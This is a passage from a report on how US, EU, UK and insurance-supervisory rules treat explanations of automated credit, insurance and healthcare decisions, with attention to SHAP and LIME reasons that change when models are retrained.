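ECOA protects lenders from civil liability for following an official interpretation in good faith. A lender that uses a traditional scorecard and a listed method can rely on this protection fairly easily, but one that uses boosted trees and SHAP may first have to show that its method qualifies.

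The four-group loan model shows how much the permitted choice of baseline can matter. The table gives the refused applicant's SHAP values with each baseline. The lowest-scoring approved group represents applicants just above the cut-off of 0.50. The two retrained models make the same decisions as the original, and the applicant scores 0.20 in all three.

| Model | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: just above the cut-off |
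|---|---|---|
| Original | Income -0.225, debt -0.175 | Income -0.40, debt 0 |
| Higher income with heavy debt now scores 0.52 | Income -0.18, debt -0.19 | Income -0.32, debt 0 |
| Lower income with low debt now scores 0.55 | Income -0.25, debt -0.13 | Income 0, debt -0.35 |

Under the original model, income is the main reason with either baseline. After the first retraining, the main reason changes to debt only if the baseline is all applicants. After the second, it changes to debt only if the baseline is the group just above the cut-off. The main reason can change with this baseline because retraining can change who is in the group. In the original model, the lowest-scoring approved applicants have heavy debts, so debt cannot explain why they scored higher. After the second retraining, the lowest-scoring approved applicants have lower incomes instead.

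A lender would struggle, however, to argue that the baseline that put debt first in the first section gives substantially similar results. That baseline was a single approved applicant who scored 0.70, neither an average applicant nor one who barely passed, and both of those comparisons put income first. The lender would have the same difficulty defending the LIME explanation that weighted all four groups equally and ranked debt first.

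The interpretation does not require a lender to fix its baseline in advance or to use the same one for every applicant. Doing both would stop the lender from choosing whichever of the two permitted baselines gives the reason it prefers. It would also make it easier to tell whether a reason changed because of the model or because of the baseline.

### Which guidance still applies

Two CFPB documents applied these duties to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB (2022) concluded that lenders must still give specific reasons when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample notices when the listed reasons are not accurate or specific. It added that accuracy alone is not enough, because vague or overly broad reasons can hide the real ones (copy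 on the website of Compliance Alliance, a compliance firm).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered 67 guidance documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03.

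The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explanation of how the law applies to complex models, but not the law itself:

| Text | Position in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, section 701(d) | In force | The right to a statement of reasons |
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | In force | Specific principal reasons |
| Official interpretation of section 1002.9 | In force | Accuracy and methods for selecting reasons |
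| FCRA | In force | Use of outside information and credit scores |
| Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn | Algorithms too complex to explain |
| Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn | Use of the sample checklist |

A lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's decisions still cannot comply with section 1002.9, because the regulation has no exception for complex models. Consumers' lawyers may also keep citing the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, gives advice in NCLC (2025) on using the withdrawn documents in litigation. Courts would not have to follow these documents but could find their reasoning persuasive.

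The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the changes took effect on 21 July. The amended regulation no longer treats a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its effects alone, and it narrows the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* strongly criticises the amendments but lists adverse action notices among the parts they leave unchanged. Plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit have asked a federal court to set the amendments aside. The amendments do not affect section 1002.9, so the duty to give reasons should remain whatever the court decides.

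Another rule, from May 2026, may make the reasons harder to study. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency dropped reasons for denial from the data it will collect on small-business lending. Business applicants still have a right to reasons, but regulators and researchers lose a possible way to compare those reasons across lenders.

### State enforcement

States can act without an AI-specific law. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who got a loan and on what terms. Most of the case concerned discrimination, but the state also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which prevented applicants from understanding their creditworthiness, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million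 Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

According to *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), the state alleged that notices often lacked specific reasons, partly because the models could not produce explanations of their decisions. Earnest's process had three automated stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score", and the first refused applicants without a green card. Under the federal interpretation, a notice to these applicants would have to name immigration status, because no later stage scored them.

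The settlement required several changes that bear on explanations:

- Earnest must use interpretable models, or systems that can accurately identify the reasons for a refusal.
- It must keep records of its algorithms, training data and parameters, and of when each model was in use.
- It must test its models for discriminatory effects every year, and again after events such as a model update.

An investigator could use the records to find the model behind an old refusal and check the stated reasons against it. Of these terms, the test after an update is the closest to a retraining requirement, but it is a test for discrimination, so a model could pass even if the update changed the main reason for many applicants.

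The settlement binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations. Metrey reports that the company neither admitted nor denied them, while ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that it denied both the allegations and any breach of the law. The case shows what one state will pursue, but it leaves open how inaccurate a notice must be to break the law.

Colorado has gone further with a law on AI decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

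Showing customers all the data lets them spot errors in inputs that the notice leaves out. Retraining the model would not affect this protection unless the bank also changed the inputs. But the full list does not show which items led to the refusal, so it cannot replace the principal reasons.

### Can software identify the right reasons?

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation software for lenders. Their 2022 report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, covers proprietary tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The researchers applied the tools to credit models of varying complexity and judged the results on fidelity to the model, consistency, and usefulness to a lender in meeting its legal duties.

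Some tools reliably identified inputs that drove a model's refusals, even for complex models. No tool did best on every test, and the results depended on both the tool and how the lender used it. These results support the view that lenders can explain complex models well enough to write notices, but they don't justify buying a tool and assuming that its reasons are accurate. They also don't show how often a real lender's notices would change after an update.

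Companies that sell these tools, including Zest AI, one of the seven, make the stronger claim that methods based on game theory give more accurate reasons than methods that remove or shuffle one input at a time. In the four-group model, for example, raising the refused applicant's income alone adds 0.40 to the score, and lowering the debts alone adds 0.50. These add up to 0.90, but changing both raises the score by only 0.50, from 0.20 to 0.70. The one-at-a-time method counts the overlap twice, while Shapley values divide it between the inputs.

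That is an advantage, but it does not show that only Shapley-based reasons are accurate, and the lender still has to choose a baseline. The vendors' argument is also about a single trained model and does not cover changes between models.

### An accurate reason may offer no recourse

Federal law does not require the reasons to tell applicants how to get approved. The interpretation's examples of reasons include "age of automobile", though the applicant may be unable to afford a newer car, and "length of residence", which does not show how long would have been enough.

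The three-factor scorecard has the same problem. The refused applicant has 95 points and needs 140. Suppose the maximum scores are 60, 70 and 55. Full marks on factor 1 would raise the total to 135, on factor 2 to 130, and on factor 3 to 110. Each factor is an accurate reason for the refusal, but improving only one would not be enough. An applicant who works only on the main reason will be refused again, even if the lender never retrains the model.

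*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) defines an input's responsiveness as the probability that a person would be approved after changing that input alone, considering only changes the person could actually make. If someone could reduce a card balance to any of five lower levels, each equally likely, and two of them would lead to approval, the balance has a responsiveness of 40%. In the scorecard example, all three factors have a responsiveness of zero.

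Cheon and colleagues used lending data to test the common practice of giving people the inputs with the largest SHAP or LIME attributions. These lists often included inputs that the person could not use to change the outcome. Some people received reasons even though no change available to them would have led to approval. The researchers call these "reasons without recourse" and propose instead listing responsive inputs, which the person could use to change the outcome.

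A US lender can list responsive inputs alongside the principal reasons for a refusal, but not in place of them. If a short credit history was the main reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can only wait. The lender could add that paying down a card balance would probably have led to approval. But the experiments with counterfactuals suggest that some of this advice would fail once the model is retrained, so a lender should check it against several retrained models before offering it.

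## What do general data-protection and AI laws require?

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions by banks, insurers and health organisations, and the explanation must describe what the system did. Neither the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the AI Act requires the explanation to stay the same after the system is retrained. Most of the AI Act has not yet taken effect.

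### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, so it covers all three sectors. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

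Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An organisation normally has one month to reply. It must also give people general information about the logic when it obtains their data, but it need not send each refused applicant an individual explanation unprompted.

### Who has to explain a credit score

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided how Article 22 applies to this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights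 as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation, because the scoring agency would not owe one and the lender generally would not have the information to give one.

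It is less clear how far this reasoning extends. A clinician who reads a risk score, examines the patient and chooses a treatment has not made a solely automated decision. If staff followed the score in nearly every case, a patient could argue that the score was the real decision. However, the judgment concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. In motor insurance, a computer may well set the premium without human involvement, and the harder question is whether a higher price affects the customer significantly enough for the rule to apply.

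### What the explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but would not disclose more, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency added nothing and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

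The customer went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data the agency had used
- the formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

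The CJEU set a different standard, under which a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must show which of their data the system used. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand either. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. An organisation cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that its model is complex.

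The judgment suggests that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank that told the refused applicant in the four-group loan model that low debt would have led to approval should probably also mention income, since the model used it too.

The judgment does not require a ranking of reasons or discuss SHAP or LIME. A European bank may therefore be able to comply without computing attributions, whereas a US lender must identify the principal reasons for a refusal.

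### Trade secrets

An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law because the interests must be weighed in each case.

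This arrangement could let an agency keep its exact weights secret while still telling a customer what would have changed the result. It may also let an authority check an explanation against the model when the customer cannot.

### Accuracy and consistency under the GDPR

The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, although the judgment sets no numerical tolerance or test. The equal weighting that Dun & Bradstreet had described to the customer led to a different result from the actual profiling, so the company had to explain how the profiling reached its result. A bank whose LIME explanation implies a score of 0.30 when the model's score was 0.20 could face a similar question, at least if the error changed the reasons the bank gave.

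The Austrian court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to verify the explanation themselves. The judgment does not give them a right to that much information. The summary at the head of the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), which advised the CJEU in the same case, lists the information's "consistency with the rating" among the issues. This concerns whether an explanation fits the score the person received, not retraining consistency.

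Retraining would have made the expert's proposed check difficult, because the check required a year of scores calculated under one rule, and an agency that retrained its model every quarter would not have them.

A bank that has since replaced its model must still explain the old one, as with late requests in the US. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping the necessary records, and it bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score.

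A counterfactual of the kind the judgment describes is about the model that made the decision. If that model is later retrained, the counterfactual can become bad advice without breaching the GDPR.

### Three articles of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, whether or not they use personal data. It places separate duties on providers, which develop a system or have one developed, and deployers, which use it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for the uses listed in Annex III and many systems in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I.

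Article 13 requires a provider to give deployers, such as banks or hospitals, instructions that help them interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 does not require the provider to give this information to applicants or patients.

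Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently "in those respects" throughout their life. These requirements apply to the system rather than its explanations, so a credit model that predicts defaults equally well before and after an update could meet them even if the update changed the main reason for many refusals.

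Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so a bank could still owe an explanation if an employee reviewed the score before refusing. If the employee had other reasons for refusing, these would presumably count as main elements too, but no attribution method would reveal them.

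The article sets no separate standard for the accuracy or consistency of the explanation, though a false explanation would hardly be "meaningful". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal the GDPR will usually apply instead.

The three articles cover different uses:

| Use | Articles 13 and 15 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
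| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing motor or home insurance | No | No |
| Public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services | Yes | Yes |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk medical devices with no use listed in Annex III | Yes, with possible limits | No |

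The credit entry leaves out fraud detection and loans to companies. The last row matters most for hospitals, because software that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate is typically high-risk as a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. In that case, the hospital owes the patient no explanation under Article 86, but the provider must still give the hospital instructions.

Some emergency triage software is both a medical device and an Annex III system. Article 86 probably covers it, because the article's coverage depends on whether Annex III lists a system, and it makes no exception for medical devices.

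### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections of the AI Act containing Articles 13 and 15 on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which include medical devices. The European Commission's guidance also gives the December 2027 date for Annex III. Neither article applies yet to any credit, insurance or health system.

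The omnibus also allows the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for certain products, including medical devices, where other EU laws provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. The amended timetable, reproduced on the *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so on its face Article 86 already applies.

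A lender could dispute this on two grounds. First, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so arguably no system legally has that status yet. Second, the amended Article 111(2) exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". This exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions. An applicant could reply that lawmakers listed the provisions they wanted to delay and left out Article 86. Because both positions are arguable, an applicant refused today has a safer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

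The exemption also depends on whether retraining changes a system's design. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that existing types of system can stay on the market without new obligations as long as their design remains unchanged. Fitting the same kind of model to newer loan records probably leaves the design unchanged, while replacing logistic regression with boosted trees probably changes it. If that is right, a private bank could keep retraining an existing model after 2027, changing the main reasons for its decisions on some applicants each time, without bringing the model under any of the three articles. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

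### Must providers disclose that attributions are unstable?

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that Article 13 requires providers to disclose circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the instability of attributions under collinearity is now a known circumstance of this kind. On this reading, a provider that uses correlated features without disclosing the instability would be in "potential non-compliance".

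The paper cites Article 13(3)(b)(ii), but the wording about risks to fundamental rights is in point (iii). Point (ii) concerns circumstances that could affect the system's expected accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Retraining can change a model's attributions without making its predictions less accurate, so point (ii) would cover such a change only if "robustness" included the robustness of explanations. That reading is hard to support because Article 15 uses the word to mean a system's resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

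Point (iii) offers better support, but the instability still has to create a risk to someone's rights when the system is used as intended. The paper's best example is an audit that uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. If the result depends on the random seed, a discriminatory model could pass the audit, which is a plausible risk to fundamental rights. Such a risk is less plausible when salary and bonus swap places in a refusal letter.

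Two other points in the same list support a narrower duty. Where applicable, point (iv) requires information about the system's ability to help explain its output, and point (vii) requires information that helps deployers interpret it. Suppose a company sells a credit model with built-in SHAP reasons, and its own tests show that the top two reasons swap ranks in 37% of retrained models. If the instructions left this out, lenders would arguably have too little information to use the reasons properly.

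The paper's claim is also too broad. It applies the duty to any model with correlated features, however weak the correlation, although the paper's own Lending Club test found no unstable correlated pairs. A provider might also supply a model without attributions and leave the bank to compute them. The paper describes the claim as its own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed. Article 13 requires disclosure of certain limits and risks, and the paper infers that unstable attributions are among them.

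### Colorado and California

Two US states, including Colorado, have rules that reach beyond lending. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered credit, insurance and healthcare, among other fields. It would have required organizations using AI systems to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed. The state postponed the law and then replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law lets bank customers see and correct the data behind a refusal, but it doesn't set a standard for how consistent the reasons must be.

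California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by the same date. When a person asks, a business must explain the technology's logic in plain language, so that they can understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them. The business must also explain how it used that output in the decision. The rules don't require the explanation to still hold after the model is retrained.

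California's rules cover lending and healthcare decisions but not insurance, and they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws govern, so many bank loan applications and hospital records will fall outside the rules. Businesses can withhold trade secrets under California's rules, whereas under the GDPR an authority or court would decide how much to disclose.

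### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which have applied since February 2026. These let organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances than before. The restrictions are tighter when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, so lenders have more freedom than hospitals or health insurers.

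An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about it and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. The Act sets no standard for how accurate this explanation must be and does not require it to stay the same after the model is retrained.

UK courts can take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU decided both cases after the Brexit transition period ended. A refused applicant can therefore argue for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but cannot assume the court will adopt that standard.

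## What do insurance supervisors require?

Insurance supervisors expect insurers to be able to explain their models' results. Under the main international and European guidance, insurers may use SHAP and LIME to do this if they document the tools' limits, but the guidance includes no test of whether the reasons given to a policyholder stay the same after the model is retrained. It mostly explains how older insurance rules apply to AI, so a supervisor who objected to an explanation would generally have to rely on those rules.

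### Where insurers have to explain a model

Insurers may need to explain a model at four points. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to offer cover and on what terms, so the explanation may concern a refusal, an exclusion or a price. At renewal, the customer can compare the new price with last year's. When someone makes a claim, the explanation may concern a denial or a referral for investigation. (Health insurers that refuse treatment as medically unnecessary must also answer clinical questions.)

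In many US states, an insurer must file its rates with the state regulator and justify them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has separate guidance for reviewing tree-based rating models. These models have no table of coefficients to inspect, so reviewers rely more on importance rankings and plots of each input's effect.

A policyholder wants to know why the premium is high and what would lower it. An actuary, who has to check that premiums will cover claims, needs to see how predicted costs vary with each input across all customers. A supervisor needs enough detail to challenge the model, including how the insurer collected the data and why it chose the method.

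The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), recommends different explanations for different audiences. Consumers should get explanations in plain language and could request, for example, a breakdown of the main factors behind a premium. Auditors and supervisors should get more technical information, such as feature importance. In some cases, insurers may withhold details from consumers, such as how they detect fraud.

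*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for C-Level Executives in Insurance* (2024), from the Actuarial Association of Europe, proposes LIME, SHAP and ICE for this work. ICE (individual conditional expectation) recalculates one customer's prediction as a single input varies. It could show a driver what the model would predict for a cheaper car, which a SHAP value does not.

### What the IAIS recommends

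The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets international standards for insurance supervision, called the Insurance Core Principles. Its application papers advise supervisors on how to apply these principles and add no new requirements. Its July 2025 paper on AI advises supervisors to require that insurers can "meaningfully explain the outcomes of the AI systems that they use". A meaningful explanation gives understandable, transparent and relevant insight into how the system makes its decisions or predictions.

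An insurer could achieve this by using only simple models, by using complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones, or by using a complex model only with an accompanying tool such as Shapley values or LIME. An insurer with a readable model therefore does not need SHAP.

The IAIS warns that even these tools have "relevant limitations", which insurers need to consider and document. Its chapter on explainability does not list them, so an insurer could mention slow computation but leave out retraining. If these limitations matter or the system poses high risks, the IAIS suggests that insurers consider simpler models. For systems that combine images, audio and text, where a good explanation may be impossible, it suggests other safeguards such as human oversight.

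Simpler models may not solve the retraining problem. As the earlier regression example showed, two correlated inputs can swap ranks in importance when an insurer refits a linear model to new records. A simple model does make the change easier to see and explain.

The IAIS discusses robustness and retraining, but in connection with a model's outputs. Its suggested tests include checking how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, and it advises insurers to retrain and validate models regularly as conditions change. It also suggests that contracts with AI vendors define a process for updates and retraining. An insurer could follow all of this advice without checking whether an update changes the reasons it gives customers.

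### What "40% impact" leaves out

The motor insurance example in the first section comes from the IAIS paper, which presents it as an explanation based on SHAP. The impacts it lists are 40% for driving history, 30% for vehicle type and 20% for location, so other inputs presumably account for the remaining 10%.

The paper does not explain how to calculate the percentages. One natural way is to divide the absolute size of each attribution by the total:

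$$\text{impact}_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

Suppose the average premium is £500 and serves as the baseline, and the inputs' effects simply add up. The table shows one customer's attributions in three situations:

| Situation | Driving history | Vehicle type | Location | Other | Premium | Stated impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +£80 | +£60 | -£40 | +£20 | £620 | 40%, 30%, 20% |
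| Much better driving record, same model | -£80 | +£60 | -£40 | +£20 | £460 | 40%, 30%, 20% |
| Same record, new model with a larger effect for vehicle type | +£80 | +£110 | -£40 | +£20 | £670 | 32%, 44%, 16% |

The customer who becomes a much better driver saves £160 but receives the same explanation. In the last row, the stated impact of driving history falls from 40% to 32%, although it still adds £80. A customer might attribute this fall to careful driving, when the only change was that the car had become more expensive to insure.

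Signed amounts in pounds would avoid both problems. For example, "Your driving history added £80 compared with our average customer" gives the direction, size and baseline.

### What to check before relying on the percentages after retraining

An insurer would first have to check that the explanation covers the whole premium. A model may predict only the cost of claims, while the price also includes expenses and profit. The IAIS reports that supervisors have often found higher profit margins on loyal customers than on new ones, typically without actuarial justification. If an insurer adds such a margin after the model has run, the SHAP values won't include it, and a customer whose renewal price rose because of loyalty may get an explanation about driving history instead.

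The insurer also has to use the same baseline and attribution method in both years. If customers become safer drivers on average, someone with an unchanged record will look worse by comparison, even under the same model.

The insurer can separate the effect of changes in the customer's details from the effect of changes in the model by running the new details through the old model. Suppose the premium was £620 last year and is £650 now, but the old model would charge £590 for the new details. The customer's changes then lowered the premium by £30, and the new model raised it by £60. Applying the new model first could divide the net £30 increase differently. Comparing the attributions in the same way would show whether the customer's details or the model had changed the main reason for the premium.

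The insurer can estimate how much of the model's change is due to chance in the same way as a bank, by retraining on the same records with different seeds and recalculating the percentages. In the sample explanation, driving history leads vehicle type by 10 percentage points. If that is the average gap across seeds and its standard deviation is also 10 points, the earlier flip-rate formula implies that vehicle type would come first in about 16% of models. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would come first in about 2%.

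These checks are inferred from how SHAP works and are not IAIS requirements. A note attached to the paper's examples repeats that the tools have technical limitations, but the customer sees only the percentages.

### The European opinion

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates national supervisors in the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets out how they should apply existing insurance law to AI. The opinion excludes systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that price life and health insurance for individuals. It covers motor and home insurance pricing, for which the AI Act adds few requirements.

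EIOPA's position on explanation tools is close to that of the IAIS. Insurers should be able to explain results meaningfully, may use tools such as LIME and SHAP, and should document and address the tools' assumptions and limitations. Addressing a limitation requires more than documenting it. If an insurer knew that two reasons often swapped order when the model was retrained, and its supervisor accepted that this was a limitation of the tool, the insurer would have to act.

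If a customer asks, the insurer should explain how the AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them, in simple language that lets them make informed decisions. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how the system works. As with global rankings in credit, this explanation could stay the same after an update that changed the reasons given to many individual customers.

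Several passages come close to a consistency requirement:

| EIOPA's wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Systems should "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Records should enable "reproducibility and traceability" | Training and testing data, and modelling methods |
| Information systems must produce "reliable, clear, consistent" information | The insurer's business activities, commitments and risks |
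| Insurers should record "pseudo-random seeds" | High-impact uses, in an annex of illustrative examples |

None of this wording requires a customer's explanation to stay the same after retraining. An insurer could use the recorded data, code and seed to rebuild last year's model and explain last year's premium, which would help in a dispute. But the insurer could not tell from these records whether another seed would have produced the same reasons. The annex lets insurers use other measures to keep models auditable if keeping these records is too burdensome.

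EIOPA also allows "statistical or stochastic" explanations in place of deterministic ones if the insurer justifies and documents the choice. It does not define these terms. They might cover a SHAP method that samples and so gives slightly different answers on each run, and also a more useful statement, such as "driving history was the largest factor in 84% of the models we trained". An insurer that wanted to disclose uncertainty about its reasons could cite this passage.

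From August 2027, two years after the opinion, EIOPA will review how national supervisors handle AI. It also plans more detailed work on particular systems and issues, so it could still address retraining.

### Does the model count as AI?

Many insurers price with generalised linear models (GLMs), which extend linear regression to outcomes such as the number of claims. Supervisors differ on whether GLMs are AI. EIOPA quotes European Commission guidelines that exclude some systems based on linear or logistic regression from the AI Act's definition, but it adds that insurance law requires proportionate governance of any mathematical model. In its draft questionnaire, described below, the NAIC treats GLMs as a form of machine learning.

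The definition should matter little for explanations, since correlated inputs can make reasons inconsistent in either kind of model, but it may affect who checks the explanations. EIOPA expects an insurer's actuarial function to control the AI systems within its responsibilities, such as those that affect its opinion on underwriting policy. In a note on EIOPA's opinion, AAE (2025) argues that actuaries are well placed to support AI governance because they already work under professional standards with disciplinary oversight.

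### US state regulators

In the United States, the states regulate most insurance. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, is a template that each state can choose to issue. Under it, insurers should have a written programme for using AI responsibly. For predictive models, the programme should include assessments of properties such as "interpretability, repeatability, robustness" and "reproducibility", where appropriate. This is the closest wording in the NAIC's documents to a requirement for consistent explanations. An examiner could reasonably ask whether an interpretation is repeatable, but the bulletin lists the properties separately and defines no test that combines them.

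The NAIC is also developing a questionnaire that regulators can use when they examine an insurer. Twelve states, including California and Colorado, have tested it since March 2026, according to working group papers in NAIC (2026). The group planned to consider a final version for adoption in November.

Version 5.0 of the NAIC's draft *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* includes only one direct question about explanations, on how the company "ensures explainability and transparency" for models that recommend or make decisions. That question appears only in the narrative form of the governance section. The alternative checklist has sixteen items on company procedures, and the closest one concerns the transparency of vendors' systems. A regulator who used only the checklist could therefore complete the section without asking how the insurer explains its own models.

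For high-risk models, the questionnaire requests the version number, the date of the last test and a description of how the company tests outputs. Its examples of what to test include accuracy, unfair discrimination and model drift, which it defines as a decline in performance when data change. It has no question about whether explanations stay the same between versions. Regulators can customise the questions, so a state could add one.

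In a presentation to the working group in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, recommended deciding in advance which changes to a model or its data should trigger another review. He also warned that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even when the insurer has changed nothing. An insurer could use a large shift in the main reasons for decisions about customers as one of these triggers, along with a fall in accuracy.

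New York and Colorado specify more fully what insurers should tell customers. Under New York's Circular Letter 2024-7, which covers AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing, an insurer that makes an adverse decision should give details of all the information on which it based the decision, including the source. The insurer cannot cite a vendor's trade secrets to justify vague reasons. An input cannot drop off a complete list by falling one place in a ranking, as it can with a list of main reasons, but a complete list gives the customer less information about which inputs mattered.

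Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 first applied to life insurers, and the state extended it to private car insurers and health plans in October 2025. It covers models that use external consumer data, such as credit records. Insurers must have a process for responding to customers' complaints and questions about these models that gives customers the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. This requirement is closer to recourse than the US federal rules on credit refusals are. A reason that depends on the random seed is arguably a poor basis for meaningful action, but this is an inference from the regulation's purpose.

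More rules may follow. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and seeking public comments.

### Premiums that depend on the random seed

In insurance, retraining a model can change the price as well as the reasons for it. In *Nagging Predictors* (2020), the actuaries Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich studied the effect on prices by training neural networks on French motor insurance data from different random starting points. They then averaged the networks' predictions, which is called "nagging", short for "network aggregating". The average became stable for the portfolio as a whole after about 20 networks, but the average for some individual policies took up to 400.

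The reason is that errors on different policies partly cancel out in a portfolio, while an individual customer gets no such benefit. If the networks are independent and one network's prediction for a policy has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the average of *M* networks has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

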